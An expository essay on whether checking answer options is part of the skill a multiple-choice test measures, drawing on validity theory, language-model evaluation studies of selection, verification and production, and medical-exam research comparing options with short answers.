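# Is checking the answer options part of the skill a test measures?

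## What makes a way of answering part of the skill being tested?

A multiple-choice test gives the examinee a question and a short list of answers, one of them correct, and the score depends only on which answer the examinee picks. Schools, universities and licensing boards use the format because marking it is fast and needs no judgment, and developers of AI language models use it for much the same reason. An examinee can work the problem out, but because the right answer is on the page, they can also test the answers one at a time, compare them with each other, or eliminate wrong ones until one remains. An old problem in the theory of testing is how much of this belongs to the ability that the score should measure.

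> What is the smallest positive integer that leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, 3 on division by 5 and 2 on division by 7?
>
> 8  23  38  128

Test makers call the question text the stem and the four numbers the options. The correct option, here 23, is the key, and the other three are distractors.

### Four routes to 23

One examinee covers the options and works out the number. It must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by both 3 and 7, so it must also leave 2 when divided by 21. The candidates are therefore 2, 23, 44, 65 and so on. The number must also leave 3 when divided by 5. Of the candidates, 2 fails this condition and 23 meets it, so 23 is the smallest solution. The examinee then uncovers the options and finds 23 among them.

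Another examinee divides the options instead of constructing the number. All four leave 2 on division by 3 and 3 on division by 5, so those conditions eliminate none of them. Division by 7 eliminates 8, which leaves 1, and 38, which leaves 3, while 23 and 128 each leave the required 2. Both remaining options meet every remainder condition, so an examinee who overlooked the word "smallest" has to guess between them.

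Someone who did read the word chooses 23, the smaller of the two remaining options. That is correct and takes about a second, but it doesn't show that no smaller positive integer works. The examinee hasn't ruled out 11 or 17, for example. The choice is justified only because the format guarantees that the key is among the options. If a smaller solution existed, none of the four numbers would be correct. Without that guarantee, the method fails. Suppose the item writer had mistakenly printed 233 in place of 23. Since 233 also meets all three remainder conditions, the examinee would be left with 128 and 233 after dividing, and would wrongly choose 128 with just as much confidence.

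A little more mathematics would make the promise unnecessary. Any two solutions differ by a multiple of 3, of 5 and of 7, and so by a multiple of 105, which means a positive solution below 105 must be the smallest. An examinee who knows this can check 23 against the three conditions and stop, having a complete proof without constructing a solution. This examinee's answer sheet would look the same as that of someone who took the smaller of two options that survived checking.

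An examinee can also reach 23 without arithmetic. Its digits, 2 and 3, are the remainders in the stem, which might draw the examinee's eye. Or the examinee might distrust extremes, cross out 8 and 128, and guess between the remaining two. That raises the chance of success from one in four to one in two, the same as for an examinee who did every division correctly but missed the word "smallest".

Everyone who arrives at 23 gets the same mark, but whether they have shown the same skill depends on what the mark is supposed to mean.

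### The construct, and two ways of missing it

A construct is what a test is meant to measure, such as mathematics achievement, general cognitive ability or depression. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* uses the term. According to NCME's *Testing Standards* page, the *Standards* is a joint product of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a proposed use, and it rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect.

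Much of this thinking goes back to Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the test maker Educational Testing Service. His 1989 chapter in the handbook *Educational Measurement* merged what had been separate kinds of validity into a single judgment about what scores mean and what follows from using them. *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, his shorter restatement from 1995, describes two threats to that judgment. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and leaves out something important in the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when a test is too broad, so that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as test takers' readiness to guess. Messick thought both threats were present in every assessment, so finding a trace of either is not enough to reject a test.

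The remainder item can have both flaws at once. If the construct is skill in solving problems of this type, the item underrepresents it, because an examinee can succeed without building a number or considering why no smaller one exists. It also rewards noticing repeated digits, which is irrelevant however the construct is defined.

Irrelevant variance can push scores either way. Messick spoke of construct-irrelevant difficulty when something extraneous makes a task harder for some people, and his example was a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading. A student who handles remainders well in Spanish but stumbles over "leaves remainder 2 on division by 3" would get a score that is too low. Construct-irrelevant easiness is the opposite case, in which extraneous clues in the item or its format let some people answer correctly by a path that bypasses the construct. He also counted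 accidental familiarity here, as when a musician taking a sight-reading test happens to have practised the piece. (The remainder puzzle is many centuries old, and anyone who remembers 23 from a book of puzzles enjoys the same advantage.)

Guessing from digits is clearly a source of irrelevant easiness. Dividing the options by 7 is harder to classify, because it exploits the format by using the options provided but also requires knowing what a remainder is.

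Messick offered no formula for such cases, and he called what counts as irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue". His example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might well be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge. American mathematics teachers, however, had drawn up content standards around a wider construct called mathematical power, of which communication and knowledge are both relevant parts. For Messick, the skill's status depends on how strong the evidence and arguments are that it is part of the construct rather than a rival explanation of the scores.

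Checking has changed status in the same way. When Dwyer and colleagues at Educational Testing Service defined quantitative reasoning in 2003, they included checking whether results are reasonable among its six capabilities. They also restricted the construct to problems that call for no method the examinee has been taught. Under that definition, any advantage an examinee gained from being drilled in the standard procedure for remainder problems would count as irrelevant variance, even though the examinee worked out 23 by the approved method. An examinee who had never seen such a problem and sensibly tested the options against its conditions would come closer to showing the skill the score is supposed to measure. Treating working the answer out as the honest route and checking as a shortcut therefore assumes a particular construct, which may be the wrong one for the test.

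### What the examinee actually did

These examinees cannot be told apart by score alone, so we also need to know their response process, meaning what they actually do, mentally or computationally, to reach an answer. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, trace interest in response processes back to the origin of the idea of validity, although the *Standards* explicitly included them among the kinds of validity evidence only much later. Researchers ask examinees to think aloud, record their eye movements, time them, or build a model of the steps and see whether it fits the answers. Messick thought such methods possibly gave the most illuminating evidence. For the remainder item, a think-aloud record would show what an answer sheet could not, namely whether an examinee knew that solutions lie 105 apart or merely took the smaller of two numbers.

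Evidence of an unexpected process does not by itself show a defect. The three associations give examples of when the process matters and when it does not. If a test is supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, it matters whether examinees reason about the material or follow an algorithm that happens to fit these particular items. But many problems can be solved correctly in several ways, and the construct may concern only whether the examinee solved the problem. In that case, the process does not matter because the claim about the score does not cover it.

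Nobody would object if an examinee combined the conditions on 3 and 5 first, instead of starting with 3 and 7 as the solution above does. Dividing the options is different because it requires a list of options, which the test supplies but many situations outside the test do not. Whether this difference matters depends on whether the score is meant to reflect performance in those situations.

### Stating the claim before judging the route

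Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, proposed a way to make that dependence explicit. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that the literature gave test makers plenty of instruction on how to collect each kind of evidence but very little on which kind they needed. He compared this to an old joke about a pilot who has lost his compass but announces that the plane is making excellent time thanks to a tail wind.

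Kane's remedy was to treat the interpretation of a score as an argument and to write it down. This interpretive argument consists of the inferences and assumptions that lead from scores to statements about people, and possibly to decisions. A separate validity argument presents the evidence for and against those inferences. An interpretation is valid to the extent that its interpretive argument is plausible and appropriate. The most useful evidence concerns the assumption that is most doubtful to begin with. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) considers the uses of a score alongside its interpretations.

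If a test is made up of items like the remainder question, one could claim that a high scorer can construct such a number. The interpretive argument would be roughly as follows.

1. Choosing 23 earns a mark, and 23 is indeed the correct answer.
2. Success on these items stands for success on other items of the same type.
3. Success with options stands for success without them.

Checking the options does not weaken the first two steps of the argument. The examinee who divides and ranks gets this item right and will probably get the next one right too, so the scores will be consistent. But consistent scores don't show that the test measures the intended skill, because construct-irrelevant variance in Messick's sense is itself reliable. A trick that works on every item raises the score on every item. The argument fails at the third step, because the same examinee, given only the stem and a blank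 line, has nothing to divide. A test maker who wants to make this claim needs evidence about that step, and more evidence about the other two is not a substitute.

Messick had pointed out the reverse of this problem in 1975, using a dictated spelling test. A report that a child failed to spell the words could be valid, but concluding that the child is unable to spell them requires ruling out deafness, inattention and lack of motivation. Similarly, inferring from a correct response to the remainder item that a student can construct the answer requires ruling out other explanations, including that the student checked the options.

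If a high score is instead supposed to mean that the examinee understands what the conditions require, the examinee must know that any given number either leaves remainder 2 on division by 7 or does not, and be able to tell which. The first two steps stay the same, but the third becomes an inference from success on these items to the ability to judge whether a number meets stated conditions. An examinee who divides 38 by 7, gets remainder 3 and rejects 38 is using that ability. Under this claim, dividing the options is central to the construct, and preventing it would make the test worse.

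Ranking the options gives only limited evidence for the second claim, which is about understanding the conditions. "Smallest" is one of those conditions. Choosing 23 over 128 shows that the examinee noticed the word, but not that they understood that no positive integer below 23 can meet the other conditions. So even as a test of understanding, the item covers the remainder conditions better than minimality. Guessing from the digits doesn't support either claim.

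Whether a way of answering counts as part of the skill can also depend on how the score is used. Messick allowed that if a test serves only to predict a later performance that requires reading as well as subject knowledge, differences in reading are relevant to the prediction. They still distort the score as a measure of subject knowledge. By the same reasoning, a firm that hires people to review other people's calculations may have good reason to want a test that rewards checking, but it would have no reason to conclude from the scores that the people it hired can do the calculations themselves.

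The framework partly guards against test makers defining the construct as whatever their test happens to reward. Under the *Standards*, validation begins with an explicit statement of the proposed interpretation, and anyone who later interprets the scores in a way that hasn't been validated must justify the new interpretation. Messick also refused to equate a score with the construct or to define the construct by the score. But a test maker can meet these requirements on paper with a description such as "measures number theory skills", which is vague enough to cover both claims about the remainder item. Borsboom and colleagues, among other theorists, reject the argument-based approach and place validity in the instrument itself, but they too would have to know what produced the 23 before they could say what the instrument had measured.

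The question for any multiple-choice score, then, is whether checking the options exercises the ability in question or substitutes for it, given what the score is meant to show about the examinee and how people will use it.

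## How much easier is it to check or pick an answer than to produce one?

If picking an answer required everything that producing it does, success with options would be good evidence of success without them. Researchers who test language models have tried to determine how much the two tasks differ. They have also distinguished a third task, judging a single proposed answer, which is easy to confuse with picking.

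### Three tasks and what each can do for the others

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) start from a question Q and the set A of all its correct answers, which may contain one answer or many. They imagine three devices that never make mistakes.

- A producer receives Q alone and returns some member of A.
- A verifier receives Q and one candidate answer, and returns 1 if the candidate belongs to A and 0 if it doesn't.
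- A selector receives Q and a list made up of one correct answer and several wrong ones, and returns the correct one.

AI researchers usually call producing an answer "generation" and selecting one "discrimination". The selector's definition assumes that the list includes a correct answer, and doesn't specify what the device does if every answer is wrong. One task counts as at least as hard as another if a device that does the first could also do the second.

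A verifier can select. It judges the options one at a time and returns the one it accepts. With four options this takes at most three judgments, because if the first three fail, the promise makes the fourth the key. A selector can't verify, however. Suppose someone wants to know whether a candidate is right, and hands the selector that candidate together with three answers known to be wrong. If the candidate is right, the selector returns it. If the candidate is wrong, the list breaks the promise and the selector may return anything, including the candidate. Being picked therefore proves nothing, and verification is strictly the harder task. (The examinee who took the smaller of the two surviving numbers in the remainder item was selecting in this sense.)

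How much easier it is to pick an answer than to produce one depends on the wrong answers offered. When they are absurd, picking the right answer takes almost no knowledge. Picking from a list of every possible answer would amount to producing one, because the list would rule nothing out.

The relation between producing and verifying depends on how many correct answers there are. When there is only one, a producer can verify a candidate by working out the answer once and comparing the two. A verifier can produce the answer only by trying one candidate after another until it accepts one. If the answer is a whole number of up to six digits, there are a million candidates, and each further digit multiplies that number by ten.

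Both halves of this argument weaken when a question has many correct answers. A producer asked for an odd number might return 7, which doesn't show whether 15 is also odd. A verifier also needs fewer attempts to find a correct answer by checking candidates. If the candidates are drawn at random from a set S of possible answers, and A is the set of correct ones, the verifier needs |S|/|A| attempts on average, which is two if half the possible answers are odd.

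Producing an answer can even be easier than checking one. Chandak and colleagues use the example of graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Anyone can produce a pair that isn't isomorphic by drawing two graphs with different numbers of lines. But checking whether an arbitrary pair is non-isomorphic can take a lot of work when both graphs have the same number of points and lines.

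### What P versus NP does and doesn't show

For questions with a unique answer, Chandak and colleagues cite the conjecture that P ≠ NP to support the claim that producing the answer is harder. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. In an NP problem, every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check that quickly. For example, a completed sudoku grid is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that quickly completes every solvable grid of any size. Most theorists expect P and NP to differ, but nobody has proved it.

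If P and NP do differ, there are problems whose solutions are quick to check but which no algorithm can solve quickly in every case. Other problems are quick both to check and to solve. Someone who knows the method can construct the answer to the remainder item in little more time than it takes to check it. The conjecture also concerns how the work grows in the worst case as problems get longer, whereas a test item has a fixed length and an examinee may have practised on dozens like it. Chandak and colleagues apply P ≠ NP to the case where the solver may assume that the answer is unique, but it isn't known to imply that solving is harder than checking in that case.

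They also mistakenly call graph isomorphism NP-hard, which would make it at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that, and most theorists doubt it. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the problem, but in 2015 László Babai announced an algorithm whose running time grows far more slowly than an exponential. Their example still works, because producing a non-isomorphic pair is trivial and no known method of checking whether two graphs are isomorphic is guaranteed to be fast.

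### When checking means knowing

Complexity theory is least useful for questions that have no quick check, and many factual questions have none. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from historical texts, asks what title Philip V held before he became king of Spain. The stem gives an examinee no condition to test the answer "Duke of Anjou" against, so judging it means knowing the fact or something close to it, such as which royal house Philip came from.

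Even so, judging a fact can take less knowledge than stating it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this by teaching language models invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote 25 facts in each of six subject areas and trained models from four open families on ten paraphrases of each fact, with no questions in the training data. They then asked the models to supply the missing name, to accept the true one and to reject a false one.

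In all four families, verification developed before production, and it could be well above chance while production was still near zero. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, production collapsed, while verification declined more gradually. When they retrained the models to replace an old answer with a new one, the models produced the new answer but accepted both as correct. An examinee in that state would do badly on an item that included the outdated answer as a distractor.

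Davidson and colleagues also looked for the gap in commercial models, using facts that vary in how much people have written about them. On scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Its two verification figures average 84%, but comparing that with 50% exaggerates the difference, because random guessing would get half of the judgments right and almost none of the scores. A model that judged 68% of the facts reliably and guessed on the rest would also average 84%. On that basis, the comparison is 68% to 50%, which is still a clear advantage for verification.

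The gap between verifying and producing answers was widest for facts with moderate coverage. The models could do neither for old or obscure facts, and could do both for well-documented recent ones. They could do both for share prices from an earlier year onward than for basketball scores, and could not fully do both for winning lottery numbers from any year. Verification also depended on which candidate answer the models were given. On weekly music charts, they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten.

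### The three tasks measured side by side

Chandak and colleagues measured selection, verification and production on the same questions. They ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions with up to ten options, and its Qwen2.5 models on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. To test selection, they gave the model each question with all its options. To test verification, they gave it the question with one option at a time, and it judged each option true or false. To test production, they gave it only the question.

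Models scored far higher at selecting an answer than at verifying or producing one. The selection scores suggest that models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters had almost mastered both benchmarks, but without the options, even models four times that size scored only around 60%. Verification scores were close to production scores, and the smaller models were worse at verifying than at producing, which doesn't fit the common assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

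The averages are similar, but results on individual questions often differ. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% on MATH by verification and about 52% by production. Agreement between the two, measured by Scott's π, was 0.43, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. With both scores near one half, that means the model got both tasks right or both wrong on roughly 71% of questions. On the rest, it either judged every option correctly but couldn't produce the answer, or did the reverse, about equally often.

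Selection agreed with production even less (π = 0.26). In 85% of the disagreements, the model got credit for selecting an answer that it failed to produce.

### How much comes from the guarantee

Verification scores were close to production scores in large part because Chandak and colleagues gave a model credit for a question only if it accepted the correct answer and rejected every distractor. Suppose a model judges any one candidate correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will judge all ten candidates correctly with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. A model that is very good at judging a single answer could therefore score only 60%.

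It could also come from one that isn't. A model that said "false" to every option would get nine of ten judgments right, and the rule properly gives it no credit. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that misunderstands a question may misjudge several of its options. The rule is a reasonable test of whether a model can settle a question completely, but a poor measure of how hard it is to check one answer.

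The same arithmetic helps explain why selection is so much easier. If the model with 95% accuracy is told that exactly one of the ten options is correct, it can guess among the options it accepts, or among all ten if it rejects them all. It then chooses the correct option about 77% of the time. It can do better if its judgments come in degrees. In the standard model from signal detection theory, each option gives the examinee an impression of correctness, the strength of these impressions varies along a bell curve, and the examinee accepts any option whose impression exceeds a threshold. An examinee who ignores the threshold and picks the option with the strongest impression will be right about 94% of the time.

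| What the examinee does with ten options | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Judges every option correctly | 60% |
| Accepts or rejects each, then guesses among those left | 77% |
| Takes the option that seems most likely | 94% |

The examinee knows exactly as much in each row. The guarantee accounts for the rise from 60% to 77%, and comparing the options accounts for the rest. Selection and verification scores can therefore differ widely even when the examinee is equally good at checking in both formats. This calculation assumes an idealised examinee and doesn't show that the Qwen models behaved this way. They may also have picked up cues in the options that have nothing to do with the question. To find out, we would need their accuracy on single judgments and some measure of their confidence, as well as the score for complete questions.

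The basketball scores give a smaller example with measured error rates. Davidson and colleagues imagine a dispute between Alice, who remembers a score correctly, and Bob, who doesn't. When GPT-5.4 judges the two claims separately, it accepts only Alice's in about 70% of cases, only Bob's in about 2%, and both or neither in the rest. Telling the model that exactly one claim is right would be enough to raise its rate of siding with Alice from 70% to 84%, because it could then toss a coin whenever it had accepted both or neither.

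People also seem to benefit from comparison. Underwood and colleagues report that in their earlier work, readers could tell authentic historical passages from a language model's imitations when they saw the two side by side, but couldn't necessarily rate a passage they saw alone.

The guarantee that one option is correct matters even if a test maker claims only that high scorers can judge answers, not produce them. An examinee who picks the right option on 94% of the questions might be able to judge the answers to only 60% without that guarantee. The test maker therefore needs separate evidence that high scorers can judge answers, which could come from items that present a single answer to judge or items whose options may all be wrong.

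### The generator–verifier gap in training

AI developers call the difference between recognising and producing answers the generator–verifier gap. It is of practical interest to them because a model that can recognise its better answers can learn from only those, without anyone giving it the correct solutions.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have a model answer a question many times, score the answers with a verifier and keep those with high scores. They define the gap as the resulting rise in accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to about 82%, a gap of 22 points. They also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest possible gain. Here that is 22 points out of 40, or 55%. If the verifier accepted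 right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

They sampled 128 answers to each question in two mathematics benchmarks, using several families of open models. The smallest models gained nothing from almost all the verification methods, even though they answered a fair number of questions correctly. For some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model, but the absolute gap did not. This suggests that a model acquires an advantage in checking as it becomes more capable, and doesn't get one automatically when answers are easy to check. The gap was also larger when the verifier was stronger and smaller when the producer was stronger, presumably because a stronger producer's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

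Most of the models gained nothing on information retrieval, whereas Davidson and colleagues found an advantage for facts. The results may differ because Davidson and colleagues supplied the false answers, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers. A model that has the wrong title for Philip V is likely to write that title and then judge it correct. Similarly, an examinee who works out a wrong answer and then finds it among the options is likely to choose it.

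Reinforcement learning provides more indirect evidence. Developers often first train a separate model, called a reward model, to score answers according to human preferences, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why this works better than training the language model directly on the preferences, since using a reward model can't add any information. They prove that the two methods lead to the same result under idealised conditions.

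Swamy and colleagues test several explanations and find most support for one that relies on the gap between checking and producing. Where a good verifier is simpler than a good producer, the reward model is easier to learn from the same data, and the second stage then has to search only among producers that a simple verifier would rate highly. "Easier" here means easier to learn from examples, not needing fewer steps of computation. They limit the explanation to problems where the gap exists. They describe the gap as widely conjectured for many problems in computer science, so their results support its usefulness more than they show how common it is.

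### Can a model produce what it can't recognise?

Picking an answer is usually easier than producing one, but prominent evidence from a few years ago seemed to suggest that language models reverse this order. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding that a human expert relies on. One of its tests compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as continuing a dialogue, summarising an article and answering commonsense questions. People and models wrote answers, which crowd workers judged as acceptable or not, and also chose answers from a set of options. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers and worse at choosing them, and on 7 both models did.

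Under West and colleagues' definition of the paradox, a person who produces as well as a model should do markedly better than the model on tests of understanding. The definition doesn't require models to be better at producing than at selecting, and in the paper's tests on images, the models scored lower on production than on selection.

Two features of the experiment also favoured production. Many of the tasks had many acceptable answers, so a model could write any good summary but had to pick the one that the dataset counted as correct. The difficulty of selection also depended on the distractors. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong ones were about something else, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were highly accurate with both kinds, which is the stronger evidence for a real difference between people and those models.

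Recent models, by contrast, seem better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. In the *Chronologic* benchmark, models write what a particular kind of author might have written between 1831 and 1930, such as a Theosophist in 1903 on the fate of the soul. Underwood and colleagues avoided multiple choice because it works as a proxy for writing only if a good answer is about as hard to recognise as to produce. To test whether that was true, they took answers that had scored below half marks and showed each one to the model that had written it, next to an authentic passage from the period. Every reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in text before answering, picked the authentic passage over its own answer in 71% to 84% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

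Since the models had done badly on all of these questions when writing their own answers, their success shows how much easier it can be to pick an answer than to write one. It doesn't show that they could check an answer on its own. Each model chose between two passages, one of which was authentic, and it might have approved its own answer if it had seen nothing else. It may also have relied on style. Underwood and colleagues trained a small classifier that could distinguish authentic passages from machine-written imitations with 88% accuracy, so a model might reject its own passage because it sounds machine-written, without noticing that a Theosophist would never have said it.

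Underwood and colleagues say their result conflicts with the paradox. They suggest that imitating the past may be an unusual task that is much easier to criticise than to perform, or that reasoning models may have changed the balance between the two abilities. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the paradox is about how models compare with people, and nobody has measured how people perform on *Chronologic*.

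## Do choosing and producing answers measure the same ability in people?

Memory researchers call producing an item from memory "recall", and judging whether a given item is the right one "recognition". People who have studied a list of words can usually recognise more of them than they can write down unaided. One simple theory explains this by saying that a person recalls a word in two steps, first bringing candidate words to mind and then recognising the right one. If so, a recognition test skips the harder first step, and nobody could recall a word that they failed to recognise.

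In *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory* (1973), Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson found that people can recall words they failed to recognize. Participants studied words paired with weakly related cues, such as "chair" with the cue "glue". They later saw a closely related word, such as "table", and wrote down the words it brought to mind, which often included "chair". When asked which of their own words came from the list, they marked only about a quarter of those that did. Yet when they saw the original cues again, they recalled more than 60% of the list. Later experiments extended the finding from studied lists to general knowledge. Since success depends so much on the cue, recognition and recall can't be a single process at two levels of difficulty.

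The reversal should be rarer in an exam, because the examinee sees the stem in both formats and multiple choice only adds the options. But a student who would have written the correct answer sometimes chooses a distractor instead, which researchers call negative cueing. Memory research therefore gives a reason to doubt that the formats measure the same ability, but the size of any difference has to be measured in exams.

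### How many points the options are worth

The cleanest comparisons use stem-equivalent items, which ask the same question once with options and once without. In *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test*, Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) made a second version of each of 100 professionally written questions by removing the options. They placed both versions in an internal medicine exam that American medical students take for a grade. Each student got two randomly chosen questions with options and two different ones without.

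Three physicians first removed 29 of the questions because they were too ambiguous without options. A question about the best next step in diagnosis, for example, has many defensible answers unless a list of five laboratory tests shows what kind of step the writer meant. On the remaining 71, students got 80% right with options and 65% without.

Random guessing explains very little of that gap. Students who guess at random spread evenly over the options, so the share who chose the least popular wrong option is a rough upper limit on the share who guessed the correct answer. On average, only 1% of students chose that option. Most of the 15 points must come from something else, such as partial knowledge that is enough to rule out some options but not to produce the answer. Some of the gap may also have nothing to do with knowledge. The correct answer to one of the 71 questions was that no further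 testing was needed, which is hard to think of when the question asks for the most appropriate next step.

The gap also varied a lot between questions, and 13 of the 71 were at least slightly easier without options. Mee and colleagues found no clear sign that these questions had an unusually attractive wrong option, which was how earlier researchers had explained such cases. *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions* (Sam, Hameed and colleagues, 2016) describes a question at the other extreme, where 141 of 266 students produced the answer and another 113 chose it once they saw the options.

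Amir Sam of Imperial College London and other colleagues followed this up in *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions* (2019), with 1,417 volunteers from 20 British medical schools. The students answered 50 questions without options and then the same 50 with five options each. Their scores rose by 21 percentage points. On the average question, 42.7% of those who had failed to produce the answer then chose it from the options, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

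Those students were reading each question for the second time, which may have helped them. To deal with this, van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, randomised which version 375 students in two courses at Leiden took first. Among first-year students, those who started with options scored 71% and those who started without them scored 57%. The students who started with options then scored 72% on the version without them, apparently because seeing the options had given away many of the answers. Only scores on the first version taken can be compared fairly, so the table uses those for Leiden. The table also includes *Very-short-answer questions* (Sam and colleagues, 2018), a trial with 299 students.

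| Exam | Gain from options | Reliability with options | Reliability without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 British schools | 21 points | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| British trial of 2018 | 17 points | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Leiden, first year | 14 points | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Leiden, second year | 18 points | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between examinees rather than chance. All four exams were more reliable without options. Some of this gain may be due only to difficulty. A question separates people best when about half of them can answer it, and most questions with options are easier than that. Mee and colleagues simulated this effect and concluded that it could account for the small reliability advantage of their own short-answer questions.

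There is less of this evidence than the number of articles suggests. In *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) tried to pool the results and found usable scores in only three studies, including the Leiden trial. In one of the other two, students did better without answer options, and the pooled difference was clear only after the reviewers dropped that study as an outlier.

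### How closely the two scores agree

A gap in average scores doesn't show that the two formats measure different abilities, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius thermometers give different numbers but both measure temperature. Messick's criterion in *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation Across Multiple Methods* (1991) is whether scores from different methods are similar enough, in what they do and don't correlate with, to be interpreted as signs of the same trait. Most researchers have started with the correlation between scores on the two formats.

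The raw correlation is too low, because chance affects both scores. Even two tests of exactly the same ability won't correlate perfectly if a student has a bad day on one of them. The standard correction divides the observed correlation r by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

> corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose scores with and without options correlate at 0.72, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.75. Dividing 0.72 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, about 0.80, gives a corrected correlation of 0.90, which estimates how closely the underlying abilities are related. Even two tests of an identical ability would correlate at only about 0.65 if they had the reliabilities from the first-year course at Leiden, 0.57 and 0.74.

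In an early study, *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977), Ross Traub and Charles Fisher gave 199 eighth-grade students the same mathematical and verbal questions in three formats: without options, with ordinary options, and with instructions to cross out every option they believed to be wrong. They found little sign that format mattered in mathematics, and weak evidence that the verbal questions without options measured something different. Traub later reviewed the research in *On the Equivalence of the Traits Assessed by Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Tests* (1993). He found that the formats seemed to measure different abilities in writing, but that any difference was small in reading comprehension and mathematics.

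*Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items* (Michael Rodriguez, 2003) combined 56 corrected correlations between scores on the two formats, taken from 29 studies. The correlations varied widely, and much of the variation depended on how the researchers had written the questions. The average was about 0.95 when both formats used equivalent question stems. It was lower when the stems differed, and fell to around 0.8 when the open questions were essays. The format itself may therefore matter less than how test makers use it, since test makers who can ask for an essay will usually ask for something that no list of options could contain.

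There are two reasons to be careful with a figure like 0.95. First, the correction depends on the reliabilities used. If both reliabilities in the example above were 0.85, the corrected correlation would be 0.85, and if both were 0.70 it would be 1.03, which is impossible. Second, the correction assumes that chance affects the two tests independently, which is false for stem-equivalent tests because they share their questions. A student who revised kidney stones the night before gains on both versions. That luck raises the correlation between them but is counted as noise in the usual reliability estimates, so the corrected figure is too high. I guess this explains part of the difference between stem-equivalent items and the rest, but probably not the low figure for essays.

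Even with a true correlation of 0.95 between the two abilities, the student who is better at choosing answers would be worse at producing them in about one in ten randomly chosen pairs of students, if both abilities follow a bell curve.

### Are the formats interchangeable?

Defenders of multiple choice can accept all this and still ask what open answers would add. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) used PIRLS and TIMSS, the large international tests of reading and mathematics, to compare how well each format predicted German pupils' school grades. Both correlated with grades at about 0.5. The correlations differed by 0.01 in reading and by 0.02 in mathematics, where multiple choice predicted grades slightly better. If producing an answer drew on an important ability that choosing one misses, teachers' grades ought to reflect it.

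A study of the American medical exam also suggests that the two formats measure much the same ability. Mee and colleagues correlated success on each question with the student's score on the rest of the exam, which was entirely multiple-choice. The average correlation was 0.18 for multiple-choice questions and 0.19 for short-answer questions. Success on the short-answer questions was therefore at least as closely related to the multiple-choice score, and the researchers concluded that the formats assess "similar if not identical constructs". However, each student answered only two questions in each format, so the study couldn't correlate students' scores on one format with their scores on the other. With correlations this low, the two kinds of question could also share one ability and differ in another.

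Students also answered faster with options, taking 83 seconds per question on average instead of 105. If the British schools had spent the same time on each format, the multiple-choice test could have had over a quarter more questions, and Mee and colleagues calculate that its reliability would have risen from 0.69 to 0.74, just above the short-answer test's 0.73. Questions that require longer answers compare less well with multiple choice. *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place*, a 2014 review by Hift, quotes the psychometricians Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer, who were still waiting for convincing evidence in favour of open questions and were "awash in evidence of their drawbacks". In their work on the American Advanced Placement exams, the multiple-choice section predicted students' open answers better than other open answers did.

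The opposing case starts with the 29 questions that the physicians threw out. A comparison of stem-equivalent items can include only questions that work in both formats, so its result applies only to those. In practice, an exam without options will include some questions that an exam with options can't, and Rodriguez found the lower correlations between exams that differed in this way. Bennett, a researcher who has written widely on open questions, argues that they tend to be closer to the tasks people meet in study and work, and that they reveal more about how examinees organise what they know. He adds that they sometimes narrow score gaps that disadvantage certain groups, particularly women. In those cases, the choice of format changes how examinees rank.

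There is also evidence that open answers help predict students' other results in ways that multiple choice doesn't. *Do Constructed-Response and Multiple-Choice Questions Measure the Same Thing?* used several years of exams from introductory economics courses at a university. The part of students' open-answer scores that their multiple-choice scores couldn't explain was related to their scores on a later exam in the same course and to their results in other courses.

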